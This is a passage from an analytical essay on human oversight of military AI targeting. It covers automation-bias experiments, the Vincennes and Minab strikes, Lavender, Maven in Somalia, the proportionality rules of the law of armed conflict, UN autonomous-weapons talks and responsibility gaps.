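A person who is half sure may reasonably defer to a partner that seems competent. The result is still worrying for armed forces, because analysts also get little feedback on most of their identifications. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and recommend repeating the work with soldiers.

### Officers' trust and cadets' values

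*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a peer adversary and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as the technology's purpose and precision and the number of civilians killed. This method, called a conjoint design, lets a researcher estimate the effect of each feature separately.

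Officers' average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 when it collected intelligence, 0.66 when it protected forces, and lower when it carried out strikes. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed it. Lushenko argues that these results contradict earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

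The survey shows that these officers distinguished between uses of AI when they had time to think. But it measured only what they said, and Holbrook's participants show how people can act when they are unsure of what they have seen. An officer could give AI a low rating for strikes and still accept its recommendation during a night shift.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) observed how people responded to advice about values. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then used a five-point scale to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. It later recommended protecting civilians, which meant more deaths in total.

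About half the cadets changed their choice after the first recommendation: 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second. The robot was about as persuasive as the person, and neither had a lasting effect on most cadets. Every cadet received some advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again.

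The cadets' choices show how easily an adviser can influence the weight a commander gives to harming civilians. That weight is part of C, the term in the strike formula for the harm done by a mistake. Changing one's mind about the dilemma is not automation bias, since the dilemma has no correct answer. A force that tests only whether its officers catch factual errors would therefore miss this influence.

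### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

According to the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but Aegis did not identify it to the crew as an airliner. Early on, an operator had picked up a brief signal with a military code, which may have come from another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had just left, and he reported an Iranian F-14 fighter. Others in the command centre then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship,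 although their own equipment showed it climbing. The inquiry suggested that stress and an unconscious effort to fit the data to an expected attack might explain this.

The Aegis crew acted against correct data from their system, but there is little sign that they distrusted the machine. They appear to have misread the data because they already believed an attack was coming. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive figures on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. A display that made the climb obvious might have helped, but training the crew to trust Aegis more would have done little. In the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, by contrast, the crew accepted a wrong classification, so a general instruction to trust the system either more or less could not have addressed both accidents.

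### Testing the remedies

Training is the most popular remedy, and armed forces are well placed to use it because, as Perry World House points out, they have unusual control over their users through doctrine, procedures and training. But the West Point comparison did not test training, because nobody was randomly assigned to receive it. An academy could easily run that experiment by having half of a class practise with a detector whose mistakes the instructor reveals, while the other half practises without being told about them. The test afterwards would have to count both how often students followed wrong advice and how often they refused correct advice, since a course that taught only suspicion could look like a success if only the first were counted.

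Training operators also can't fix bad procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who wrote them are at fault.

A stated error rate would tell an analyst how much to rely on a detector. Some evidence suggests that people respond to cruder information too. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in training, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In their experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not have improved anyone's answers.

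Outside an experiment, such information helps only if it is accurate for the current conditions. If a detector is right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent in fog, a single average would mislead the analyst in both. She needs the rate for the current weather and terrain, and someone has to measure it.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust in a healthy-meal planning task. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that time to deliberate before any advice might help with more serious decisions. But participants in their own experiments had already committed to an answer, and they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. None of the participants saw the advice first, so they might have given way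 even more often if they had.

Recording an analyst's first answer also preserves evidence of any disagreement with the machine. The force can then send the case to somebody else, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, rather than let the analyst's change of mind decide it.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which explanations reduced aversion to military AI and led people to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive will lead people to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. An explanation such as "eight axles, missile tube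 visible" is more useful, because the analyst can look for the axles and the tube herself.

According to the same review, the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and check it independently. This fits the earlier calculation about unrelated errors, but the aircraft experiment supports it only modestly. When Horowitz and Kahn hid more of the aircraft and shortened the time limit, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often.

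An analyst with 590 alerts doesn't have time to check each one against an independent source, such as a radio intercept. She could check only the alerts on which she and the detector disagree, but she would then miss the mistakes they share. Before a strike, the force would need a second source even when the analyst and the detector agree.

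## Speed and volume: when approval stops being a check

Finding a second source for a target takes time, and software that speeds up analysis doesn't add hours to a reviewer's day. If the number of proposed targets grows but the number of reviewers doesn't, each target gets less attention.

### More targets, the same hours

Suppose a headquarters has 30 people who each review proposed targets for eight hours a day. With 1,000 targets a day, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each. With 5,000, that falls to 2.9 minutes, and the headquarters would need 150 reviewers to get back to 14.4. The staffing figures are invented, but the two daily totals are those reported for Maven before and after it gained language models.

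How many mistakes rushed reviewers miss depends on how long a proper check takes. Suppose 2 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, for example because a barracks has become a clinic. A full check takes ten minutes, because the reviewer must compare a recent image with an old one and search public records, and it catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. A quick read of the file catches 10 per cent.

| Targets a day | What the reviewers do | Wrong targets proposed | Caught | Approved |
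|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Full check of every target | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5,000 | Quick read of every target | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 5,000 | Full check of 1,440 at random, no check of the rest | 100 | 23 | 77 |

Targets increase fivefold, but the mistakes that get through increase about twentyfold. The reviewers could improve on the last row by checking the oldest entries and the targets closest to homes first.

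They also don't have to review everything the software processes, because a force strikes far fewer targets. At the average rate of the Iran campaign, about 340 strikes a day, 240 hours would allow 42 minutes per strike. Review can therefore still be careful when the system is fast. But a person or a ranking first has to reduce 5,000 candidates to 340, and the triage trap applies to that step.

The pressure on reviewers is worst when a force also wants to strike many targets at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war. According to The Intercept (2026), the monitoring group Airwars found that far more sites were targeted in the first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign, but cautioned that the number of targets alone can't predict the harm to civilians.

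Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule that a person must approve each strike does not set a minimum review time, so reviewers can comply with it whether they spend 14.4 minutes on each target, 2.9 minutes, or a few seconds.

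### What a real check needs

An approval works as a check only if the reviewer would probably have refused a bad target. That requires at least four things:

- Enough time to do the work, measured against how long a full check takes.
- Information that did not come from the file under review. Reading a file for an hour won't reveal a mistake if everything in it repeats the same old database entry.
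- Authority to refuse. If time runs out before the reviewer has finished, the target should come off the list, because otherwise delay counts as consent.
- A record of refusals and the reasons for them, so that the force can see whether reviewers ever stop anything.

Katrina Manson describes an army targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item. According to GZERO Media, she thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding as the process speeds up. The targets he accepted may all have been good, but his clicks were no evidence that they were.

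As with overrides of planning software, a refusal rate near zero is hard to interpret on its own. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners notice. A headquarters could do the same with false files, such as a known hospital entered as a barracks, provided it removes them well before anyone plans a mission.

### The school at Minab

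On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026), the air strikes on Iran began at 9:45 that morning, staff were reportedly calling parents by 10, and the missiles hit the school a little less than an hour later.

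The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show one compound in 2013 and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. An Associated Press assessment, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also dates the fence and the conversion to more than a decade ago. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from the town.

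The American target database still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a product of the 1980s that relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool not linked to MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

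The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrance and the painted walls were already there. A newer picture would have helped, but a careful look at the old one might have been enough.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the final weeks, drawing on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, which left planners less time to settle the target list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so staff fed the Minab entry into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. In past wars, staff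 had spent hours listing targets and assessing how they fit the aims of an operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

Several people could still have caught the mistake. Commanders can order target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder called it unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting.

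Civilian-harm teams might also have reviewed the site. Michigan Public (2026) explains that these teams check that targets are military and help draw up no-strike lists, which include schools. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. Such a review had become routine but was not compulsory, and nobody knows whether it would have led anyone to question the target.

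The most damaging claim comes from three unnamed sources, who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab, relaying CNN's report, quotes one source: "It was obviously old info."

Much of this story rests on people who would not give their names, so the claims need sorting by their basis.

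| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, who said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with one; UN investigators |
| The school was visibly separate from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| The United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target | Finding of a UN fact-finding mission, which the Pentagon declined to discuss |
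| An analyst recorded the changes in an unconnected system in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Officials ignored alerts about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources, through CNN |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Staff vetted the target, or failed to | Not known |

Cooper's remark comes from Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), which also gives two of the death tolls. Minab's prosecutor reported 156 dead, and independent investigators reported 157, including 123 children. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, or 182 in all. The U.S. government had not confirmed any figure when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike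 on Iranian school* (2026) appeared in March, and a journalist Fox interviewed doubted the Iranian figures. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) offers some outside support for the tolls, since its researchers matched names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and coffins.

Hegseth announced the formal investigation on 13 March and said Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to lead it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold it back at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release appears to have been reported by early December. The House committee's draft of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completion,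 and the Senate's draft has similar language.

### Did AI play a part?

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed the staff who compile target lists over many years. Early coverage had blamed AI. Minab was a fixed site on an old list, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software might well have prevented the mistake, because an internet search would have turned up the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

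Six months later, officials cited by the Los Angeles Times described a larger role for AI. They said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials couldn't explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies. The Straits Times credits the same finding to a Bloomberg News investigation, so the two articles probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

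The headlines make these accounts seem harder to reconcile than they are. Nobody has published evidence that a computer-vision model labelled the school a naval facility. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* reports that Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, told The New York Times in March that this possibility could not be ruled out. But later reporting traces the label to an old entry made by a person, which Maven passed on.

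The staff reportedly mistook the lack of a flag from Maven for a sign that the entry was sound. Suppose 2 per cent of entries are out of date. If a program flags 90 per cent of the outdated entries and none of the others, an entry without a flag has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being out of date. If the program doesn't check for old data, the chance is still 2 per cent. Staff who don't know which program they have can't tell the two cases apart on the screen. The mistake is an example of automation bias by omission, and part of the remedy is to tell people what the software does not check.

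The CNN account is harder to reconcile with the rest. If the platform did display alerts, staff had the warning they supposedly expected from Maven. The alerts may have been in a different program, or staff may have seen so many that they stopped paying attention. The published reports don't settle this.

The missiles would quite possibly have hit the school even without Maven. The entry was wrong before the system existed, planners wanted to strike the Guard's navy, and officers working by hand could have copied the old coordinates. AI's strongest connection to the deaths is through the schedule. The administration chose to strike 1,000 targets in a day, and software that cut the work of listing targets from hours to minutes made that plan easier to carry out, but it did not speed up checking what a building was now used for.

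### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

Lavender, a separate system, scored people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Officers knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

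At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, less than one day's work for the imagined headquarters with 30 reviewers. At 14.4 minutes each, it would take 8,880 hours. The check itself was also limited. Confirming that the target is a man catches cases where the software has marked a woman by mistake, but not those where it has marked a male policeman or relative whose phone use resembles a militant's. If the 10 per cent figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, and a longer look at the same data might not have cleared many of them.

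The army denied the account. In a statement to The Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Days later, in *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (2024), The Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk in which a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to help find Hamas members.

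The video undercuts the army's claim that it does not use AI to identify people, but it doesn't show how long analysts spent on each person. The 20-second figure still rests on an unnamed officer's account, and the army's answer describes its rules, which may differ from what people did under pressure. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that it is difficult to establish the exact role of such a system in a particular use of force without privileged access. The army could show how long analysts spent by publishing its logs, if they record when an analyst opened and approved each file.

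### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, concludes that harm to civilians in Somalia rose after Maven arrived. It finds no evidence that the system reduced that harm, although supporters of AI targeting argue that it should reduce civilian deaths by making strikes more accurate. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Maven reached an American base at Baledogle in December 2017, after developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. One of the project's leaders told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

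The second conclusion is much stronger than any claim that Maven caused the rise, because a lot else changed at about the same time. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 American air strikes there in Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 in Donald Trump's first four, a rise from 6 a year to about 55. If Maven had halved the number of civilians killed per strike, civilian deaths per year would still have risen more than fourfold. Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived.

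The number of civilian deaths is disputed. US Africa Command acknowledges that its operations in Somalia over the years have killed 6 civilians. Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"). A comparison over time could give different results depending on which count it uses.

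Using civilian deaths per strike instead of total deaths would remove the effect of volume, but the bigger problem is that the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Suppose the average rose from 0.3 civilian deaths per strike before Maven to 0.5 afterwards, and 20 of the 100 later strikes used it. Both rows below fit these invented figures.

| | Deaths per strike with Maven (20 strikes) | Deaths per strike without it (80 strikes) | Average |
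|---|---|---|---|
| Maven made strikes deadlier | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maven made strikes safer while looser rules made the rest deadlier | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An outsider can't tell from the average alone which row is true. The Pentagon could find out by comparing strikes of the same kind in the same months with and without Maven. Until it publishes such a comparison, Maven's supporters have no public basis for saying that the system has saved civilians in Somalia.

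Maven's role in one 2019 strike in Syria is public. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the vehicle's three occupants died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

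Maven seems to have worked correctly at Barisha, since the vehicle it detected was there. But the commander needed to know who was in the vehicle, and the detection gave him one more decision to make in the middle of a raid.

### Using saved time for review

Faster analysis could also improve review. Suppose a headquarters needs 500 staff-hours a day to prepare 1,000 target files, and software cuts that to 50. If the commander moves the freed 450 hours to review, review time rises from 240 to 690 hours a day, or about 41 minutes per target. That requires keeping the staff and holding the number of targets at 1,000. In the Iran campaign, the number of targets went up while the Pentagon cut the teams that check for civilians.

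Software can do some of the checking too. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 5,000 targets are wrong. Suppose an automatic cross-check flags 70 of those and 5 per cent of the 4,900 correct ones, making 315 flags. Reviewers need 52.5 hours to check the flagged targets fully, and they catch 56 mistakes. In their remaining time they can check another 1,125 targets at random and catch about 6 more. About 38 wrong targets still get through, compared with 77 without the cross-check and 4 when there were only 1,000 targets. Automatic checks can therefore offset much of the effect of higher volume, but not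 all of it.

They work only if they use information from outside the target database, and the 2019 note shows that such information can exist for years without reaching anyone. An enemy might also put a false school on a public map to protect a barracks. Checking that would take a reviewer ten minutes, as long as a flag leads to a human check and doesn't automatically remove the target. Reviewers also have to read the flags, which CNN's sources say officials did not do before Minab.

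There is very little evidence so far that such checks work. The Los Angeles Times quotes one person familiar with the matter, who said that Maven's new functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many targets the functions re-examined, how many of their flags were right or how many mistakes they missed.

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers. The comparison would need an error rate, and the armed forces don't have a usable one. The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare* reports that Cooper told senators his command had one active investigation into civilian casualties from more than 13,600 strikes. When senators asked him about public reports of damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, he said the military had "no way" to corroborate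 them and acknowledged that his command had not investigated them. His figure counts only active investigations, so it can't show whether targeting with Maven is more or less accurate than targeting without it.

More review also requires people who know how to do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

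## Which judgements have to stay with people

If armed forces struggle to fill targeting posts, they have to choose which decisions the people in those posts should spend their time on. A decision might be kept with people for two different reasons. The first is that people make it better than machines do. Engineers can test that claim, and the reason no longer applies once a machine does better. The second is that people must make the decision even if a machine would make it better. For example, if a program could tell the guilty from the innocent more accurately than a jury, it would still be an open question whether a court may imprison somebody based on the program's output.

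Debates about military AI often confuse the two. It helps to examine the four most common arguments premise by premise and ask what would follow from each if the machine performed better than a person.

### Choosing aims and weighing losses

The first argument builds on the difference between prediction and judgement:

1. A decision to attack depends on an aim and on the weights given to possible gains and losses, which are B and C in the strike formula.
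2. Facts about the world can inform those weights but do not determine them.
3. Somebody therefore has to choose them, and choosing to kill on a country's behalf takes authority from that country.
4. A machine has no such authority.
5. So people must choose the aims and the weights.

Philosophers would dispute the second premise, because if there are moral facts, some weights are correct, and a very capable machine might find them. The conclusion holds even if the machine would choose better, because the third premise is about who may decide, and being right doesn't confer that power. A retired general may have better judgement than the defence minister, but she still can't order an attack.

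Someone who accepts this argument could still object that people need to state their weights only once, as officers already do when they write the rules for automatic air defence. The argument doesn't require a person to be involved each time a rule is applied, but writing the rule is harder than it sounds.

Suppose a commander allows any strike on a launcher as long as she expects the strike to kill at most two civilians. If the software finds 100 launchers, each at that limit, her rule allows 200 deaths. She may have thought two deaths acceptable for one launcher and never considered 200. She could add a cap of 20 deaths in total, but the software might reach it on the first ten launchers when an eleventh is about to fire. She could have the software rank the launchers by danger, but destroying a launcher matters much less once the enemy has run out of missiles. Each change to the rule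 requires another judgement, and she learns which changes she needs by looking at particular cases.

People can therefore set weights in advance for a limited area, period and type of target, as long as they revisit those weights. Some questions don't fit even that arrangement, because a government has to answer them again as the war changes. James Johnson, writing for CSIS, lists several, such as which interests justify sacrificing soldiers' lives and when a state should seek peace instead of escalating.

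### What the law of armed conflict requires

The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Many of its rules also bind those countries as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as obligatory.

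Three of its rules matter most here:

- **Distinction.** Forces may attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a school or a house is civilian.
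- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. Attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

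The legal argument for a human decision runs as follows:

1. The proportionality rule requires a comparison between expected harm and anticipated advantage.
2. No formula settles that comparison, so it takes judgement about the particular circumstances.
3. The duty falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and they are people.
4. So a person must make the comparison for every attack.

Software can help with one side of the comparison. Suppose analysts think a strike on the launcher has a 70 per cent chance of harming nobody, a 20 per cent chance of killing 5 villagers and a 10 per cent chance of killing 20. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. A program can do this sum and, with good data, estimate the chances as well.

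Military advantage has no unit of measurement. Destroying one launcher out of forty may barely reduce the attacks on an airfield, while destroying the last one may end them. The law also provides no formula for weighing three deaths against a working airfield. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would be unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm.

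American forces have used a threshold called the non-combatant casualty value to decide which strikes to refer to a higher level. The threshold determines who weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, but not the result.

A machine may still be able to make the comparison. A language model can weigh unlike things in words, much as an officer does, and may be more consistent from day to day. The argument for a person therefore rests on the third premise, about who has the duty. The drafters in 1977 had people in mind, and a machine can't owe a legal duty.

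The law requires a person to make the comparison for each attack, but it leaves unclear how many targets, how large an area and how long a period one attack can include. Additional Protocol I doesn't limit an attack to one target. An officer who switches on an air-defence battery for an hour has arguably made a single decision covering everything it fires at in that hour. On a stricter reading, each engagement is a separate attack and needs its own assessment.

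There must be some limit on the area and time that one decision to release a weapon can cover. An officer who releases a weapon over a whole province for a week can't estimate the civilian harm, so she can't weigh it against the military advantage. The duty to cancel a mistaken attack also supports a limit, because a mistake can't become apparent if nobody is watching and the weapon doesn't check for one.

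The duty to take precautions can also favour using software. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and technical means available. If software finds outdated target entries better than staff do, doing everything feasible may well include using it. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), the lawyer Natali Gbele argues that a commander who relies on such software must also check whether it is reliable. In her view, having a person approve a result shaped by opaque or poorly tested software isn't enough to fulfil the commander's duty to verify.

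### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have spent years trying to write more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group working on the rules, the GGE on LAWS, replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

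The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the report was adopted, he had explained in a session, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon may fall outside the definition if planners have picked the specific group of targets it attacks, such as one formation of vehicles. It falls inside if they name only a class of targets, such as missile launchers, and the weapon chooses which ones to hit.

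According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report from the UN talks affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

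The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked states to keep the wording on predictability and reliability. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed two rules that the draft report lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These objects are still military when the weapon finds them, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the afternoon.

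States that accepted the September report interpreted it differently. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that control and judgement do not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said that states should choose the forms of control for themselves and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria, which wanted negotiations on a treaty, said the outcome was well below its expectations.

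Most states want to go further. The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* that the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 in October for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. Human Rights Watch counts 70 parties to the convention, a majority, in favour of negotiating. But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

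The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia held up the agenda by objecting to the presence of observers. It ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the agreement does not settle whether any future measures would be binding. For now, forces have to rely on the general rules of 1977 and their own policies. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software like Maven as long as a person orders each strike.

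### Someone to answer for the decision

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a machine that learns and then chooses its own targets leaves nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias had already called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Sparrow's reasoning has four steps:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if somebody can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths.
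2. The programmers could not predict the machine's choice, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless.
3. So when the machine kills the wrong people, nobody can fairly take the blame.
4. So armed forces should not use it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In the accidents Elish studied, including the crash of Air France Flight 447, human operators absorbed the blame for the failure of a whole system over which they had limited control. A reviewer with 3.6 seconds per target is in the same position. Adding a human approver can therefore make accountability worse, because an inquiry can blame her for signing off on a mistake she could not have stopped, and the people who set the pace may escape attention.

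Sparrow's critics point out that commanders already answer for what they delegate. Soldiers are unpredictable too, and Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent and punish breaches by people under their command. The comparison isn't exact, because a program can't share responsibility for a crime as a soldier does. The commander answers for her decision to use the program.

That is enough when she knows the risk. If tests show that a program picks one wrong target in every 1,000 and she authorises 2,000 attacks, she has accepted about two attacks on wrong targets and can't claim that nobody could have predicted them. A fault that no reasonable test would have revealed is a harder case. Perhaps nobody deserves punishment for it, but the same is true when a hidden flaw in a bomb's fin sends it off course. The government can still explain what happened, compensate the families and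 fix the fault.

Applying Sparrow's first premise could also lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that in one campaign people would kill 100 civilians by mistake and a machine would kill 50. A force that rejected the machine because nobody could be blamed for a particular death would be accepting 50 more deaths. It could instead use the machine and make a named officer answer for choosing it, its settings and where it operates.

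After a strike, investigators have to find out who made which choices. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal scholar Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that the attackers intended to hit civilians or knowingly accepted the risk. She says that platforms like Maven let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag old data. She argues that setting up these functions badly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. An officer who configured a filter months earlier may therefore be more at fault than the one who approved the strike, and investigators could learn this only from a log of settings and decisions.

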